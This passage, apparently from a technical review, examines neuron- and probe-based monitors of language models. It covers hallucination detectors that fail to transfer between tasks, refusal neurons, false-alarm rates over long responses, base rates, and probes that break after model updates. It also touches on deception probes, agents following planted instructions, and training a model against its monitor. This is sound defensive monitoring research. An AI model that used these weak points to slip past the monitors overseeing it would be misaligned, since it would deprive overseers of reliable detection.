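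The best transfer is between legal and science questions. In Mistral 7B it reached 0.873 from legal to science and 0.845 in the other direction, and in Llama 3.1 8B the science classifier did slightly better on legal questions than the legal classifier (0.754 against 0.747). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects need structured logical reasoning. But the legal and science sets are the only two with multiple-choice questions, so the classifiers may instead share neurons that respond to choosing between listed options.

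Some transfers had AUROCs far below 0.5, meaning the classifier scored right answers higher than wrong ones. The lowest was 0.210, for Nemotron-Mini-4B from code to moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that some neurons predict errors in one subject and correct answers in another. The answer format could also produce this result. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model answers "yes", whether or not the answer is right. If 80% of the model's wrong answers about code are "yes" and only 20% of its right ones are, the neuron's AUROC for detecting errors there is 0.80. If the proportions are reversed for moral questions, its AUROC there is 0.20.

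#### Chain-of-thought prompting

Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the experiment with an instruction to think step by step. Within-set AUROC rose slightly on average, from 0.783 to 0.806. In six of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the model gave identical answers with and without the instruction. Detection improved in 18 of the other 24 and got worse in six. On trivia, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 for Mistral 7B and fell from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama 3.1 8B.

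An AUROC of 0.995 is so high that some superficial feature may be distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The labels came from matching text, so a long response that never stated its answer in the expected form would be labelled wrong and might be easy to recognise.

The instruction also changed how many neurons the classifier selected. On trivia, the number fell from 131 to 55 for Nemotron-Mini-4B and rose from 71 to 171 for Phi-3.5-mini. Each classifier was trained and tested with the same kind of prompt, so these results don't show whether a monitor built on direct answers would work on step-by-step ones.

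### Different subjects or different tasks

The six sets differ in what counts as a wrong answer, as well as in subject. A wrong answer to a trivia question is usually a false statement of fact. In the financial set, it is a disagreement with annotators about whether a sentence sounds positive, and in the moral set, it is a disagreement about whether an action is acceptable. Calling all of these "hallucinations" uses the word too broadly. The large gap shows that a classifier trained on one task often fails on another, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the change of subject.

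Cavus and colleagues trained a detector for Gemma 3 4B on each of three question sets and tested it on the other two. The comparison is useful because all three sets ask for short factual answers, and the same program marked them all.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the tested set | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Biomedical | 0.868 | 0.969 | 78.1% |
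| Trivia | Search engine | 0.721 | 0.702 | 65.3% |
| Biomedical | Trivia | 0.626 | 0.811 | 50.2% |
| Biomedical | Search engine | 0.646 | 0.702 | 50.0% |
| Search engine | Trivia | 0.684 | 0.811 | 62.2% |
| Search engine | Biomedical | 0.809 | 0.969 | 54.0% |

All six transfers stayed above chance, averaging 0.726, compared with 0.827 for detectors tested on their own set. On search-engine questions, the detector trained on trivia did slightly better than the one trained on search-engine questions. The average loss is less than half of what Vaddi and Vaddi found, which suggests that the type of task matters a great deal, although the two studies also differ in their models and in how they calculate the contribution scores.

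The last column shows a different failure. The search-engine detector ranks biomedical answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its balanced accuracy is 54.0%, close to the 50% it would get by giving every answer the same label. Most of the scores must lie on one side of the threshold. Changing the threshold could fix this without changing the neurons.

*H-Neurons*, the original study of hallucination neurons, also tested only short factual questions. Averaged over its six models, classifiers trained on trivia were right 78.8% of the time on new trivia, 68.8% on search-engine questions and 71.4% on biomedical questions. Classifiers that used random neurons were right 57.2% and 58.3% of the time on the last two.

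Probes on hidden states show a similar pattern. *Rift* (2026) studied deception in a small Qwen model and found that probes transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but every prompt followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that a stricter test would also change the format, since the probe may be recognising the template. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained hallucination detectors on one collection and tested them on another. The detectors scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question answering, depending on the model, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the training collection contained summaries. Including a task in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to another dataset for that task.

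There is also evidence that format does not explain everything. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the directions that separate factual from hallucinated text in three datasets. They think these directions differ because the types of hallucination differ, and not just because of artefacts in the datasets. To separate the two explanations in the case of neurons, a study would need questions in one format on many subjects, and questions on one subject in many formats.

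Tasks can share a signal even when a probe trained on one fails on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lie scored about 0.28 on other kinds of truth and falsehood in Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe trained on all kinds did well on each. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that training on several datasets instead of one raised the AUROC of Mistral 7B probes by 42 and 33 percentage points on two sets of questions. Calibrating on a mixture of tasks is therefore worth trying before building a separate monitor for each. When wrong answers are scarce in a new area, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) finds that training on one to ten positive examples generally works better with many negative examples than with equally few.

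NEAT seems to transfer better than hallucination detectors. Liu and colleagues calibrated it on competition mathematics and tested it on graduate-level science questions, where it saved 18% to 32% of the tokens in their four main models and changed accuracy by less than two points. Every solution in both sets ends with the same end-of-thinking token, so the exit neurons have the same target in both. These results cover multiple-choice questions that need long reasoning, and provide little evidence about open-ended writing or conversation.

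### Different kinds of refusal

A model may also use partly different neurons for the same behaviour on different topics. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B by their estimated effect on whether a response to a harmful request begins as a refusal. The top-50 lists for harmful requests in general and for requests about suicide share 66% of their neurons. The highest-ranked neuron for harmful requests in general isn't among the top 500 for suicide.

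Chance variation probably doesn't explain the difference. Two halves of a set of general prompts gave lists that shared 47 of 50 neurons. The suicide list could be noisier if it came from fewer prompts, but that wouldn't normally move a neuron from first place to below 500th.

A monitor that reads only the top general neuron could therefore miss refusals of requests about suicide. Reading all 50 would be safer because most of them appear on both lists, but the monitor could still do poorly on one kind of request even if its average accuracy is high. Anyone testing such a monitor should report results separately for each kind.

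### False alarms over thousands of tokens

If a monitor makes $n$ independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and a response of 10,000 tokens, this is 63%. Reducing it to 5% would require a rate per token of about 1 in 195,000.

The probability of a false alarm in a response can be much lower if neighbouring tokens have similar readings. If readings are identical within each stretch of 50 tokens, a 10,000-token response has only 200 independent chances of a false alarm, and the probability falls to 2%. The total number of false readings stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer responses.

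Without knowing how the readings depend on one another, one can say very little. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general limits:

$$p \le P \le \min(1, np)$$

For the 10,000-token response, the chance of at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%. The practical solution is to count alarms per response, by running the monitor on harmless responses, recording the highest score in each, and using these maxima to set the threshold.

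Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate takes more data than many studies collect. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent harmless responses are needed to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future ones will raise an alarm, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. This requires setting the threshold at the highest score among the 59. With 20 responses, the number of problems NEAT uses for calibration, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed with the same confidence is about 14%. The guarantee also assumes that future responses resemble the calibration ones.

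Gao tested this with probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in text it reads. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, one probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, although its AUROC was 0.92. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the harmless test cases. A threshold that keeps false alarms rare depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, which hardly affect the AUROC.

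#### Averaging and successive crossings

Averaging the score over several tokens reduces random variation. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 on ordinary text and 2 when the behaviour is present. With a threshold of 1, a single reading of ordinary text raises a false alarm 16% of the time. Averaging 16 independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 and makes false alarms rarer than 1 in 30,000.

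Correlation removes much of this benefit. If every pair of readings has a correlation $r$, the standard deviation of an average of $w$ readings is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(w-1)r}{w}}$$

When $r$ is 0.5, the average of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 0.73, and the false-alarm rate is still 8.5%. Averaging over more tokens cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.71. Averaging also hides short signals, since a spike of 8 at a single token adds only 0.5 to an average over 16 tokens.

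Requiring several crossings in a row has the same weakness. If 1% of ordinary tokens cross the threshold independently, three successive crossings happen about once in a million positions, and a 10,000-token response has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the overall rate is still 1% but each crossing has an 80% chance of continuing at the next token, the same response contains about 20 separate runs of crossings. About 13 of them last three tokens or more, so the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms. The number of tokens the rule should require depends on how long false crossings usually last, which can be measured on ordinary text.

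### How many alarms are true

Even a correct false-alarm rate doesn't show how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on the base rate, the share of responses in which the behaviour really occurs. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate per response, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

In the earlier example, the base rate is 1%, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 responses, the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are true. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the base rate and the false alarm rate.

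| Base rate | True alarms, 5% false-alarm rate | True alarms, 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 32% | 82% |
| 93% | 99.6% | nearly all |

The last two base rates come from *HalluScan* (2026), which found hallucinations in 93% of responses to its scientific questions and 2.5% of responses to its commonsense questions. Thresholds chosen on the sets with many hallucinations had an F1 score of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, only slightly better than the 0.05 from flagging every response. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

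The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only sends the response to a second, slower check, it may be acceptable for just 15% of alarms to be correct, because the second check processes only 585 responses instead of 10,000. If an alarm blocks the response, most of the blocked responses would be to harmless requests. Base rates matter less for early exit, since nearly every reasoning trace eventually reaches a point where it could stop.

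### When the model changes

Developers often update a model after someone has calibrated a monitor for it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and then applied them unchanged to modified versions of those models. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least fragile.

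Checking only the AUROC after a model update can miss a large rise in false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC changed by less than 0.006. An equal shift in all the scores would have this effect. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Adding 1.3 to the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, leaves their ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged but raises the false-alarm rate to 15%.

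The scores can also shift in the other direction. Between two releases of Mistral 7B Instruct, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but the share of harmful prompts detected also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who looked only at the number of alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

If the ranking still holds, the repair is simple. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold until the intended 1% of them exceeded it again, which required no new labels. If the ranking has deteriorated, Duan's method may help. It uses unlabelled texts to learn a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, and it repaired all 111 failed cases in a targeted test. But the map might need to read many other neurons, and a monitor built on a few neurons would then lose its simplicity. The selected neurons may also stop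 being the right ones, as they did during pretraining in some models.

Stored prompts aren't enough to recalibrate NEAT after a model update, because NEAT reads text that the model writes. The updated model may reason in a different style or stop at a different point, so someone would have to generate new solutions with it. Twenty solutions of average length for the 7-billion-parameter model total only about 75,000 tokens, and NEAT's calibration needs no labels.

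Training a model against its monitor can also make the monitor uninformative.

### When the monitor changes the text

A monitor that intervenes also affects its own later readings. NEAT's calibration solutions contain all the model's doubts, but once the program blocks "Wait", the model continues with text it might not otherwise have written. Removing the doubts could move the model towards stopping, which would raise the similarity to the stored pattern and trigger an exit. In the geometry problem, the similarity may have risen after the block because the solution was finished, because of the block, or both. Blocking the same words at random points before the model has found the answer could show whether the block alone raises the similarity.

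Interventions can do harm even when a monitor detects failures well. Gao cites a critic for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.94 but could lower the agents' success rate when its warnings triggered interventions. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, and a monitor flags 90% of the failing attempts and 5% of the successful ones. If intervening rescues a tenth of the flagged failures but ruins half of the flagged successes, it adds 1.8 percentage points to the success rate and removes 2, a net loss of 0.2 points.

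The monitor's records also become harder to learn from. When the program ends a solution early, nobody finds out whether the model would have corrected itself, so recalibrating on these records would leave out the cases that test the exit rule. A simple safeguard is to choose a small random share of responses in which the program logs the monitor's decision but doesn't act on it.

### Access and inference software

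An early-exit monitor needs control over the output as well as access to activations, because it has to change logits or insert a token before the model writes the next word.

Gao measured how much copying one layer's activations delays a 7-billion-parameter model. There was no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% increase for eight requests at once, not including the time to compute a score. The copied data took up 4 to 41 mebibytes.

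The engineering can take more effort. NEAT runs in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, but Liu and colleagues expect that highly optimised software may need extra work. Several common optimisations get in the way:

- Large models often spread each layer over several GPUs, so the program has to collect the chosen neurons' activations from different devices.
- Some software records a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replays it for each token, which can skip monitoring code that runs outside that sequence.
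- In speculative decoding, a smaller model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts only some of them. The monitor has to discard its readings for the rejected ones.
- Servers often store their computations for a repeated prompt and reuse them. The neurons' activations on that prompt are then missing unless the server stores them too.

Changing the hardware seems to matter less. Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU and got slightly different activations in 16 of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.

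Companies that serve their own models can solve these engineering problems, but not necessarily the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, concludes that changes in the kind of input remain difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers. Its probes monitor only what users send, and it leaves open whether a probe could flag a response partway through.
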